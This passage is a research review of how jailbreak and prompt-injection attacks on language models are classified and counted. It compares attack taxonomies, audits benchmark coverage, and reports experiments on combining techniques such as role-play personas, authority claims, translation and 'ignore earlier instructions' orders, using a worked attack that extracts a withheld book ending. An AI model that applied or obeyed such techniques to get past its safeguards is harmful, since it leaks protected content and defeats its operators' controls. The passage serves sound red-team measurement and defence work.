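The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. To apply them, an annotator looks for the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six things. Many of the rules for telling the classes apart follow from this. For example, a claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but the same claim made through a fake system label is structural spoofing. Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is also social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

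To test whether six classes are enough, Damianakis and Psounis compared them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label lists. They matched 779 categories to at least one class, set aside the other 709 as describing something else, such as an attack's goal or delivery, and found none that needed a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they did the matching themselves and set aside nearly half of the categories. One of the six classes, instruction manipulation, is also the default label for any injection that fits nowhere else, so no attack can be left without a class.

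Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, argue that the text alone is not enough. Suppose a document includes an instruction to email the finished report to a particular address. If the user asked for a summary, an assistant that sends the report has fallen for an injection. If the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, it has done its job. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the injected text together with the user's task and the system, using nine questions with two possible answers each:

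- Does the system trust the source?
- Is the attack in one piece or spread over several inputs?
- Can the user see it?
- Can a person understand it without decoding or translating it?
- Does it depend on a condition?
- Does it try to change the agent itself, for example by writing to its memory?
- Is it on the user's topic?
- Does it try to change which tools the agent uses, or only the content of its output?
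- Does it disrupt the user's original task?

This scheme fits the mathematics of covering arrays well. Its nine two-level factors have 2⁹ = 512 combinations and 36 × 4 = 144 pairs of levels. If every combination were possible, six tests could cover all 144 pairs, according to the formula for two-level factors.

### One message under four schemes

The detective-novel attack, with its scene, editor claim and Welsh translation, can serve as a test case. The schemes for injections need an application to be involved, so suppose a library runs an assistant with instructions never to reveal a book's ending. The attacker posts the Welsh message as a comment on a page of book reviews, and a reader asks the assistant to summarise the page. The likely labels are as follows.

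| Scheme | Label | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | role-play, if the attacker types the message directly | the editor claim and the Welsh |
| Iyer and colleagues | safety bypass by indirect injection | the scene, the editor claim and the Welsh |
| Damianakis and Psounis | instruction manipulation, fiction, authority claim, language switching | the comment as a route to the model, and the reader's task |
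| Chang and colleagues | untrusted source, one piece, visible, needs translation, unconditional, leaves the agent unchanged, on topic, changes content only, preserves the task | the scene and the editor claim |

The MLCommons tree covers neither planted text nor multilingual attacks, so its annotators would have to ignore the planted comment and the Welsh. They might still disagree about how to classify the scene, because role-play belongs to Overt Carriers but Maple and colleagues also list "scenario-based scaffolding" under Composition & Ordering.

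In the Palo Alto Networks matrix, the message falls in a cell with no leaves. Iyer and colleagues explain that such an attack has to get past two defences, because the model must first treat outside text as an instruction and then ignore its safety training. They note that real attacks of this kind usually place persuasion or obfuscation inside the injected text. If the attacker typed the message directly, the annotator would have to choose between Persuasion, for the scene and the editor claim, and Obfuscation, for the translation.

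The other two schemes complement each other because each records details that the other omits. Replacing the fictional scene with a threat would change the PIAtlas labels but none of the nine answers, while a decision by the library to trust its members' comments would change one of the nine answers but none of the labels. A red team counting combinations of jailbreak techniques needs something like PIAtlas, and one testing an assistant that reads outside material also needs to vary the conditions that Chang and colleagues describe.

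### Clean counts or visible combinations

Exclusive labels simplify the arithmetic because the category counts add up to the number of attacks and each category has its own success rate. Maple and colleagues worry that giving a prompt several labels would inflate coverage figures and make different releases of a benchmark hard to compare.

Suppose a red team runs the three-part attack on 100 novels and gets 30 endings. With exclusive labels, it reports 100 role-play attacks with a 30% success rate, and readers would not know that it had also tried authority claims and translation. With multiple labels, it reports 100 uses of each technique and each pair of techniques. This is more informative, but the worry about inflation is justified. The red team never tested an authority claim by itself, and reporting a 30% success rate for each technique would count the same 30 endings three times. If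 the model could barely read Welsh, the translation would also have masked the other two parts, and the report would overstate how well they had been tested.

Still, multiple labels seem better for measuring coverage, because a red team can get exclusive counts from them by marking one label on each attack as dominant, but can't recover the missing techniques from an exclusive label. It is also hard to judge which technique is dominant by reading an attack. One model may produce the ending because of the scene and another because of the Welsh, and the red team could only find out by testing the attack with one part removed.

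### How reliably people and models apply the labels

People can't label attacks consistently until they agree which attacks are the same. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names across 259. A red team that compiled its catalogue from paper titles could list one technique many times and count each name as a separate success. Merging the names took more than 50 hand-made groups of variants, plus rules to avoid merging specific attacks into general terms such as "gradient-based".

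Iyer and colleagues used a language model to classify about 95% of their attack groups, then checked 200 of those classifications by hand. They judged 92% to be correct, and only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category. Two people who independently labelled 115 attacks agreed less often, choosing the same matrix cell 86.1% of the time. Their kappa for the 507 leaves was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

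A second language model labelled the same 200 attacks. Its labels matched the first model's on the target, meaning what the attacker wanted, for 94.5% of the attacks, and on the full cell for 80.5%. For 14% of the attacks, the labels matched on the target but differed on the technique. This makes technique coverage less reliable, because changing the labelling model could switch a cell from untested to tested.

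The agreement figures for PIAtlas are higher, but they come from an easier test. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack texts and quote the words that justified each label. One of them labeled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's labels, and they compared the two sets. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 would mean identical sets of labels. The only human labeler had helped design the taxonomy, so the comparison can't show whether outsiders would apply the rules in the same way. High agreement is also easier to reach for classes, because instruction manipulation makes up about half of all class labels on attacks from published benchmarks. Giving every attack that label would get about half of the labels right.

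Damianakis and Psounis also checked whether the labels match patterns that software can find without them. They used a language model to turn 4,663 attack templates into numerical representations, instructing it to represent how each text was constructed, and then grouped similar templates automatically. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups matched the labels with a score of 0.51, compared with 0.36 without the instruction. Within a single benchmark, two templates with identical techniques fell into the same group 98% of the time, against 39% for templates with different techniques. But templates from different benchmarks almost never shared a group, even when their techniques were identical. The labels therefore reflect something in the text, but the groups also depended strongly on each benchmark's writing style. A red team that used automatic groups to estimate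 its variety of techniques could easily mistake a change of style for a new technique.

### How many parts an attack has

The main advantage of labelling pieces of text is being able to count them. Damianakis and Psounis report that the median template from published benchmarks combines two classes and three techniques. About 38% of the 4,663 templates use a single class, 77% use one or two, and none uses more than five. Similarly, none of thirteen real injection incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026 needed more than three classes.

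These figures suggest that tests of pairs and triples would include most attacks of the kinds already published. But instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the templates, so a template with two classes usually has only one other class. The most common pair is instruction manipulation with structural spoofing (1,633 templates), which accounts for nearly every template that uses structural spoofing. Among pairs of other classes, the most common are social engineering with scenario framing (482 templates) and social engineering with structural spoofing (428).

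One benchmark, ASB, also has a large effect on the totals. It supplies 2,000 of the templates, made by inserting 400 tool names into a handful of wrappers. About 1,200 of these contain only instruction manipulation, and they make up two thirds of all single-class templates. Only about 22% of the 2,663 templates from other sources use a single class. Attacks that people write individually may therefore have more parts than the overall median.

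The counts reflect what researchers chose to publish and don't show which combinations work best. They also don't limit how many techniques an attack can combine, since an attacker who learns that developers test pairs and triples can add a fourth.

### What makes a good primitive

The schemes differ, but they use similar tests to decide what gets its own entry. A useful primitive is distinct from the others, can be recognised in the text and varied independently, and is relevant to a defence.

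A distinct primitive cannot repeat an existing one under a new name, so the 29 names for GCG would not count as 29 primitives. Chang and colleagues add a dimension only if the existing ones cannot fully express it, and Maple and colleagues revised their tree until no two leaves described the same mechanism.

A primitive is recognisable if an annotator can identify it without guessing what the attacker intended or how they found it. This rules out search methods such as GCG. The prompt contains only a meaningless string, which a person could in principle have found by luck, so Damianakis and Psounis label the string and ignore the search. The criterion also counts against labelling prompts by "dominant mechanism", since dominance isn't visible in the text.

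Separate variation matters most for covering arrays, which depend on a tester being able to change one factor while keeping the rest fixed. Chang and colleagues give a good example with visibility and readability, which a tester can vary independently. A plain instruction in a web page's hidden code is invisible but readable, while an encoded instruction in the page's main text is visible but unreadable. Instruction manipulation as a class can't be varied separately, because every injection contains an instruction that a tester can't remove. Its individual techniques are easier to vary. For example, a tester can easily add or leave out an order to ignore earlier instructions. Ordering can't be varied separately either, because it means nothing until an attack has at least two parts, so it is better treated as a property of a composite than as a primitive.

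The last test is whether the distinction matters for defence. Chang and colleagues require this of every dimension. For example, controls that limit what untrusted text can do may stop an ordinary injection but not one that stores a rule in the agent's memory, because the system may later treat that rule as trusted. Damianakis and Psounis require a distinct defence for a new class but not for a new technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when its prompt included a taxonomy of techniques, which is some evidence that such distinctions help defenders directly. But a catalogue tied too closely to current defences would need rewriting whenever those defences changed.

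The tests can conflict. A book club scene and a radio quiz scene are distinct, recognisable and easy to swap, but the same defence would probably stop both. It makes sense to treat them as two variants of one primitive, fictional framing, unless experiments show that a model responds to them differently. Splitting entries more finely quickly increases the number of pairs to test. The six classes of PIAtlas form 15 pairs, its 34 techniques form 561, and its 131 sub-techniques form 8,515. A red team with a small budget could cover every pair of classes and still leave most pairs of techniques untested, so it needs to state which level its coverage figure refers to.

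## Audits of benchmarks and red-team logs: which parts and pairs get tested

An audit sorts the attacks in a benchmark or red-team log into categories and counts which categories and combinations appear. In 2026, three teams audited widely used benchmarks, each using its own categories, and found that the benchmarks concentrate on a few kinds of attack. The apparent size of the gaps depends on what each team counted as one attack and what it counted as covered.

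### Goals and techniques

Iyer and colleagues first used their matrix of four attacker goals and six techniques to measure the coverage of three benchmarks. HarmBench has 18 jailbreaking methods and 510 harmful requests, InjecAgent has 1,054 prompt injections aimed at AI agents, and AgentDojo has 629 test cases in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The team read each benchmark's documentation, then matched each HarmBench method to a leaf of their taxonomy and looked up the leaf's cell in the matrix. The attacks in InjecAgent and AgentDojo don't correspond to individual leaves, so the team placed them by route and goal. A benchmark fully covered a cell if it had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and partly covered the cell if it had one to four methods.

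The table gives the number of leaves in each cell, with letters where HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) or AgentDojo (A) has tests.

| Goal | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-Modal | Indirect Injection | Model Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
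| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench has only three methods in its Instructional cell and two in its Cross-Modal cell, so a stricter count that leaves out these partly covered cells gives four, or 17%. Iyer and colleagues also mapped AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. None added a cell, because they test jailbreaks based on obfuscation or persuasion, which HarmBench already includes.

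InjecAgent and AgentDojo fall in exactly the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although Iyer and colleagues describe these original three benchmarks as having no cells in common. Once the three extra benchmarks are included, only the two partly covered cells depend on a single benchmark.

In covering-array terms, the matrix has two factors, goal and technique, and its 24 cells are all the pairs of their levels. The benchmarks include three of the four goals and five of the six techniques, but they omit three quarters of the pairs.

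The 25% figure understates coverage for a red team that only tests prompts typed into a chatbot. Half of the 18 empty cells are in the bottom row or the last column. Attacks in the bottom row slow a system down or run up its costs, and a benchmark that only checks answers can't detect them. One published attack made models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning text while their answers stayed correct. Testing the last column requires access to a model's internals. The chatbot red team needs only the top row, minus the cells for planted text and model internals. HarmBench reaches all four remaining cells, so its coverage for this team is 100%.

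That figure overstates coverage, because a single cell can hold many techniques. The Obfuscation cell has 125 leaves. HarmBench has ten methods in that cell, all of them automated searches for text that makes a model comply, and none of them translates a request. A red team that relied on HarmBench to test the detective-novel model could therefore mark obfuscation as covered without trying a request in Welsh.

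The coverage figure also changes if cells are weighted by their number of leaves. The six cells with any coverage contain 409 of the 507 leaves (81%), and the four with full coverage contain 278 (55%). Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because counting leaves gives benchmarks more credit for testing what researchers already study most. The leaf count also treats every leaf in a covered cell as tested, although HarmBench has only 18 methods for the 364 leaves in its four cells.

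### How the attack text is built

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks with the six classes of PIAtlas. A template is a reusable attack text without the attacker's request. They counted a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates contained that class. The table gives the percentage of templates containing each class in six of the benchmarks.

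| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
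| PIArena | 495 | 97 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 | 5 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |

The first four are agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences. Each covers two to four classes, and together they cover no class that AgentDojo lacks. None of their templates uses scenario framing, so a defence could stop every attack in all four and still fail against an attack that uses a fictional scene. Developers also can't assume that attackers use the same mix of classes as benchmark authors, since attackers who faced live defences in a public competition used a very different mix.

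The gaps are wider for pairs of classes. AgentDojo has only four classes, so it can include at most six of the 15 pairs, and a benchmark with two classes can include only one. Of all 4,663 templates, only 75 combine scenario framing with output coercion, for example by giving the model a persona and forbidding it to refuse.

The number of templates is a poor guide to their variety. ASB's 2,000 templates cover two of the six classes, while 20 templates from an early research paper cover all six.

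The 5% rule distorts the comparison for small benchmarks. AgentDyn gets credit for obfuscation because of one template out of 11, and AgentDojo because of three out of 36. PIArena gets no credit for scenario framing, although about 20 of its 495 templates use it. Publishing the number of distinct templates in each class would avoid this problem.

Scores also depend on which attacks an auditor counts as relevant. The benchmark Agent-SafetyBench scores six out of six, but 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks rather than injections, and the other four contain only instruction manipulation.

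### Pairs of properties in nine benchmarks

Chang and colleagues set out to measure combinations and chose nine injection benchmarks for their diversity. Some, such as AgentDojo, are fairly general, while others focus on attacks with a single property, such as changing an agent's memory or being split across several web pages.

Chang and colleagues then labelled each benchmark by the smallest unit for which they had enough information. In AgentDojo this was each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, which gave 949 units. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, has 208,095 distinct attacks, but they labelled only its four scenarios. The full data for AgentPI were not public, so they worked from the description in its paper.

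For each unit, they answered each of the scheme's nine two-valued questions or marked the answer as unknown. For example, AgentDojo doesn't specify whether the system trusts the source of the injected text. Their answers describe what the attacker intended rather than what happened. If they described outcomes instead, an attack designed to leave the user's task intact would look like one designed to disrupt it whenever a weak model failed to finish that task.

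Chang and colleagues thought covering all 512 possible configurations was too difficult, so they looked at the 144 pairs of answers to two different questions. They counted a pair as covered if it appeared in at least one of the nine benchmarks.

The benchmarks cover 125 of the 144 pairs and miss 19 (13.2%). Each question has one answer that is less common in benchmarks, such as "hidden" rather than "visible". Of the 36 pairs that combine two less common answers, 15 (41.7%) are missing, compared with four (3.7%) of the other 108 pairs. Testers have therefore tried attacks with one unusual property, such as hidden attacks or attacks on memory, but far fewer attacks that combine two.

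A total of 87% is not very reassuring, because pairwise coverage is a low bar. Six well-chosen tests could include all 144 pairs if every combination were feasible, yet nine benchmarks with more than 200,000 attacks between them miss 19. Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each of the 512 configurations for an imaginary email assistant, which suggests that none of the combinations is contradictory. They also labelled six real attacks on deployed systems, chosen to be very different from one another, and by their labels those six cover 108 pairs, or 75%.

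Missing even one pair of answers leaves a quarter of the 512 configurations untested, because the other seven questions can still be answered in 2⁷ = 128 ways.

The total is also for all nine benchmarks combined, and a developer who uses only one will cover much less. Most of the benchmarks consist mainly of attacks that are visible, in one piece, readable, unconditional and not aimed at the agent's memory or settings. A benchmark containing only attacks with those five properties could cover at most 74 of the 144 pairs, or 51%, even if its attacks varied in every possible way on the other four questions.

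The count of 19 is somewhat uncertain. Chang and colleagues treated encoded and translated attacks differently because testers can easily make them from existing attacks. If they counted pairs with these attacks as covered, the published benchmarks miss more than 19 pairs. The number could also be lower, because some of the unknown answers may be for pairs that the benchmarks include. Some answers also depend on judgement. In a test of automatic labelling, Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might reasonably treat them as the same.

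Some gaps take much less work to fill than others. A tester can encode an existing attack without changing anything else in the benchmark. Testing an attack that waits for a condition, changes the agent's memory or arrives in several pieces usually requires rebuilding the attack or the simulated system.

### A log of attacks by people

The same kind of counting works for a red team's log. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes an exercise in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent a two-hour session attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They had nine tasks, such as eliciting biased statements or getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The organisers collected 1,364 dialogues of about three attack messages each and labelled every dialogue by hand with all the techniques in it. The shares in the table total more than 100% because many dialogues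 have several labels.

| Family of techniques | Dialogues | Share of dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
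| Ready-made automatic attacks | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in just over half of the dialogues. One variant, in which the student has the model play another AI, appeared 240 times, more than the number of dialogues with encoding or privilege escalation combined.

The students favoured impersonation, which appeared in more than three times as many dialogues as data poisoning (here, gradually filling the conversation with misleading material). Success rates don't explain this preference, because data poisoning did slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The students may have used the techniques they knew or found easiest to write.

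Totals by family give only a rough idea of how often two families were combined in one dialogue. Here, 110 dialogues used no technique and 1,254 used at least one. The counts for impersonation and conflicting goals add up to 1,320, so at least 66 dialogues must have combined the two, and as many as 624 could have. To find the true number, a red team has to record the full set of labels for each dialogue, as the organisers did here.

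Some pairs appear only a few times in their records. The most successful pair, dictating how the model's answer should begin and mixing a harmful goal with a legitimate one, appeared in 20 dialogues and succeeded in six. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%. The observed rate of 30% is also likely too high, because the best result among many pairs is often partly luck.

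The exercise involved students on one course, a single small model and short sessions, so a professional red team would probably produce a different mix of techniques. It still shows that a log of more than a thousand attacks can be heavily skewed towards some techniques. An organiser who counted techniques during the sessions could have asked some students to try the neglected ones.

### A benchmark with a secret attack set

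Outsiders can't audit the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 in the same way, because its attack set is secret. Maple and colleagues wanted at least one attack for every leaf of the consortium's tree, but settled for covering every category in this release. They took attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invented none. They sorted the tree's mechanisms into three tiers, using the first for reported scores and keeping the other two for research and future expansion.

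The team tried a range of settings for each attack on about 15 practice requests and three models, and kept the ones with the highest success rates. This makes the benchmark a harder test, but only a few of each attack's possible variants represent its leaf. Settings that worked poorly on those three models might work better on another.

The benchmark's twelve attacks may cover as few as eight of the 17 leaves (47%), one per category, and at most twelve (71%). The published results omit one attack because of a problem with the automated judge. It was the only attack in the Content Framing & Deception category, so the results cover eleven attacks and seven of the eight categories. Since each attack has only one label, the labels don't show which pairs the benchmark tests.

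The team published the tree, the scoring rules and the average results for each category, but withheld the names of the attacks, the prompts and the code. They argue that publishing these could help attackers, and that developers could tune their models to the known prompts without making them safer in general. These are good reasons, but without this material outsiders can't check whether each attack belongs in its category or works as its inventors intended. They also can't relabel the prompts to see which techniques occur together, as Damianakis and Psounis did with public benchmarks.

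MLCommons keeps the full records and offers controlled access to authorised auditors and researchers. A member organisation has already used this access to review the attack implementations, but that is a weaker check than a review by someone with no connection to the consortium. MLCommons could also publish the number of leaves covered in each category, which would reveal little to attackers and give readers an exact figure instead of a range from 47% to 71%.

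### Interpreting empty and filled cells

An empty cell may stand for an attack that is impossible on a particular system. If an assistant has no lasting memory or settings, an attacker can't change them, so one of the nine questions in Chang and colleagues' scheme has only one possible answer. This reduces the number of possible pairs from 144 to 128. A red team that still counts the other 16 will report gaps it can never fill.

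A cell may also be empty because of how researchers sorted the attacks. The matrix used by Iyer and colleagues has five cells with no leaves. Two would require an attack to defeat two defences at once. The team regards the other three as plausible attacks missing from its collection of papers. One is stealing information through indirect injection, yet InjecAgent alone has 544 tests of it, made by pairing 32 attacks with 17 user tasks. Another is disrupting a service through images, audio or video. The papers do include such attacks, but the team classified them under neighbouring cells.

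Even a real gap may not matter much. None of the three audits weights its cells by how much harm an attack could do or how often attackers use it. Iyer and colleagues argue that attacks on a service's availability deserve more attention because they can impose unlimited costs. This argument is strong for a company that pays for every answer its chatbot gives, but weaker for someone running a small model on a laptop. The most direct way to find out whether a gap matters is to write tests for it. Chang and colleagues found that some attacks generated this way succeeded where the originals had all failed.

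A filled cell can be just as misleading, because the audits record only whether a benchmark contains a combination. One poorly written example is enough to fill a cell, and even a well-written one may not reveal a weakness in a single attempt. A useful audit would list the number of distinct attacks and the number of trials in each cell.

Coverage also goes out of date. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreak Foundry* that researchers keep publishing new jailbreaks after a benchmark's attack set is fixed, so the benchmark omits more and more of them. Iyer and colleagues counted 357 claims of a new attack in the papers they collected from the first half of 2026 alone. Some of those attacks probably repeat older ideas under new names, but a benchmark whose attack set was fixed in 2025 contains none of the others.

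## Controlled experiments: what happens when two techniques are combined

Untested combinations of techniques matter only if combinations behave differently from their parts. Researchers can check this by testing each technique alone and then both together. In the broadest such experiment, most pairs did no better than the stronger of their two techniques. A few did better, but which ones varied by model. Smaller experiments have found anything from large gains to losses, and whether a pair counts as an improvement often depends on what it is compared with.

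### Every ordered pair of twelve techniques

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple techniques, such as translation, role-play and fictional scenarios. For each pair, a language model rewrote 520 harmful requests using the first technique, then rewrote the results using the second. The team sent the final prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

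When tested alone, most techniques were weak, with an average success rate of 14.8% on GPT-3.5, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 7.0% on GPT-4. Fictional framing was the exception, at 47% to 70%.

A pair had to pass two tests to count as successful. To pass the completeness test, both techniques had to be recognisable in the final text, since the second rewrite can erase the first. Language models judged this and matched the team's hand labels 91.67% of the time on 266 prompts. To pass the validity test, the pair had to have a higher success rate than either technique alone, counting only the prompts in which both techniques survived. An answer was a success if one automated judge found it unsafe and another found that it fulfilled the original request. The safety judge matched 94.35% of the labels in a public dataset of 10,798 model outputs.

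Many pairs scored low on completeness. On DeepSeek, the median pair kept both techniques in only 134 of the 520 prompts, or about a quarter. Bugnot and colleagues dropped every pair below the median for its model, which left about half of them. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. These percentages count the dropped pairs as failures. Among the pairs that the team compared with their parts, about 10% to 28% passed.

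Some pairs rarely succeeded even when both techniques survived in the combined prompt. In one group, which combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with techniques that reword or disguise the request, both techniques survived in 338 prompts on average, but the success rate was 0.76%. Strong techniques were also often less effective when combined with another. Fictional framing, for example, generally did worse with a second technique than alone, whichever came first.

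The order of the techniques had a large effect on whether both survived. When the first technique altered characters, such as by scrambling spelling, the pair often failed the completeness test because the garbled text interfered with the second rewrite. Pairs that used argument-based techniques were more likely to keep both. In the detective-novel attack, a language model asked to turn a scrambled message into a book club scene might not understand the message well enough to write the scene. Scrambling the scene after it is written avoids that problem.

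Much of this incompatibility therefore comes from the rewriting procedure rather than the target models. An attacker who writes prompts by hand, or pastes fixed pieces together, can combine techniques that the procedure failed to keep together. A red team that uses automatic rewriting should check that the final text contains both techniques before counting a pair as covered, because for the median pair with DeepSeek, three quarters of the prompts lacked at least one.

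### What to compare a pair with

Bugnot and colleagues compare each pair of techniques with the more successful of the two used alone, but this is one of several possible baselines. Suppose the detective-novel model gives away 3% of endings when asked plainly, 10% when the attacker claims to be the editor, 15% when the message is in Welsh, and 20% when the attacker does both. The table shows the rate that each of four baselines predicts for the pair.

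| Baseline | Prediction | A higher rate would mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Best part | 15% | the pair beats the better technique alone |
| Additive | 3 + 7 + 12 = 22% | the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects |
| Independent attempts | 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5% | one combined message beats two separate ones |
| Multiplied odds | 39% | the techniques strengthen each other's effect on the odds |

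The 20% pair outperforms the better of its two techniques used alone but falls short of the other three predictions. Researchers could therefore truthfully report either that the techniques reinforce each other or that they interfere, depending on which prediction they use as the baseline.

The additive baseline comes from factorial experiments, which test every combination of the factors' levels. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which applies it to programming tasks, defines the interaction as the actual result minus the sum of the unmodified result and each factor's separate effect. For the pair above, this is 20 − 22 = −2 percentage points. Logistic regression, a common statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, combines effects by multiplying odds by default. The editor claim raises the odds of success from 3:97 to 10:90, which multiplies them by about 3.6,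 and Welsh multiplies them by about 5.7. Multiplying 3:97 by both numbers gives odds of about 0.63, or a 39% success rate.

Independent attempts are a natural baseline for a red team, since a real attacker can send two messages. The 23.5% figure assumes that success with one technique doesn't change the chance of success with the other on the same novel. The two messages together would get 15% of the endings if the editor claim worked only on novels where Welsh also worked, and 25% if the techniques never worked on the same novel.

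Researchers can avoid this assumption by counting the requests that at least one technique breaks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, did this for three versions of an automated attack, which use role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. On the open model Mistral 7B, after three rounds of refinement, the versions broke 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 requests. If their successes were independent, at least one version would be expected to break 93% of the requests, but the actual figure was 88%. Across two models and three attack lengths, the prediction was always too high, by one to five percentage points. The independence assumption may be less accurate for techniques that are more similar.

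The comparison also gives the separate techniques two messages and the pair only one. If the attacker sent the combined message twice and the tries were independent, the pair would get 1 − 0.80² = 36% of the endings. But repeated tries often fail on the same novels, so the real figure would be lower. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) handles this by giving every attack in a group the same number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each.

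Comparing overall rates can also hide new failures. If the Welsh editor got only 12% of the endings, the pair would fail the best-part test, even if neither technique had gotten any of those endings alone. For a red team looking for weaknesses, the number of newly broken requests is at least as useful as the overall rate.

### Chance, selection and older models

If a technique's true success rate is 10%, the rate measured on 520 requests has a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 520), or about 1.3 percentage points. The error is larger for pairs, because their rates use only the prompts in which both techniques survived. For a pair with 134 such prompts and the same 10% success rate, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the error on the difference between the pair and the single technique is about 2.9 points. A gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance.

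Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests and no correction for multiple comparisons. They compared about 66 pairs with their parts on each of three models, or about 198 comparisons, and a pair passed if it beat its better part by any margin. A pair exactly as good as its better part would pass nearly half the time. If every pair merely equalled its better part, about ten comparisons would pass by chance even at a conventional 5% significance threshold. A simple correction that divides the threshold by 198 would require a gap of about ten points for a pair like the one above.

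Chance casts more doubt on the positive results than on the negative ones. If most pairs had worked as well as the better of their two techniques alone, about half of those compared should have passed, but far fewer did. So most pairs probably were worse, at least when built this way, but any particular pair that passed needs a repeat test.

The comparison may also be skewed by selection, because the team calculated each single technique's rate on all 520 requests but each pair's rate only on the requests whose prompts survived, which may be easier or harder than average. Suppose a technique succeeds on 10% of all requests and 15% of the surviving ones. A pair that succeeds on 13% of the surviving requests would pass the test even though it did worse than that technique on the same requests. Recalculating the single-technique rates on the surviving requests would fix this.

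The classifiers add some noise. If their errors are independent, two classifiers that are each right 91.67% of the time are both right for about 84% of prompts, so roughly one prompt in six has a wrong label for at least one technique. The safety judge seems less worrying, because two techniques scored 0.0% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would be very unlikely if the judge often mislabeled refusals as successes.

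Bugnot and colleagues deliberately chose old target models, because newer ones might block all the weak techniques and leave no interactions to study. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the success rates may be a poor guide to current systems. Luo and Han tested three well-known fixed personas, with five tries per request. The personas succeeded on between 2% and 64% of 100 requests on GPT-3.5, but on at most 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of tries did better on the two newer models, at 7% and 5%, so adding a persona made the attack weaker on them.

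### Combinations that helped

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains from combining techniques. They used an automated search to find persona descriptions that made models refuse less often, then added a persona to each of four existing attacks without rewriting the attack text, so both parts always remained intact. They tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the 520 requests that Bugnot and colleagues later used, and on 1,200 prompts from another benchmark.

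GPT-4o-mini complied with 4.8% of the 520 requests when they were unmodified, 5.0% with the persona, 48.1% with a persuasion-based attack, and 68.1% with both. The combined rate is far above both the 48.3% predicted by the additive baseline and the 50.7% expected if the two techniques were independent attempts.

The published rates are enough to apply three baselines to all the combinations:

| Test set | Combinations | Beat the better part | Beat the additive prediction | Beat independent attempts |
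|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 plain requests | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,200 jailbreak prompts | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The second row is less impressive, probably because the 1,200 prompts were already jailbreaks. Adding a persona and another attack to them combines at least three techniques, and the unmodified prompts succeeded 22% to 26% of the time. Some margins are also tiny, with one combination beating the independent-attempts prediction by only 0.2 points.

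The refusal rates suggest why the persona helped. The persona alone cut GPT-4o-mini's refusals of the 520 requests from 98.7% to 1.3%, but it barely raised the success rate because the model gave evasive or harmless answers instead. The persona and the other attack seem to remove different obstacles, so neither has its full effect alone. A red team that tested the persona alone and measured only the success rate would have dismissed it as useless.

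However, the size of the gain depends on how one measures harm. The judge also rated answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Adding the persona to the persuasion attack on GPT-4o raised the success rate from 54.6% to 71.2% but lowered the average harm rating from 3.30 to 3.14.

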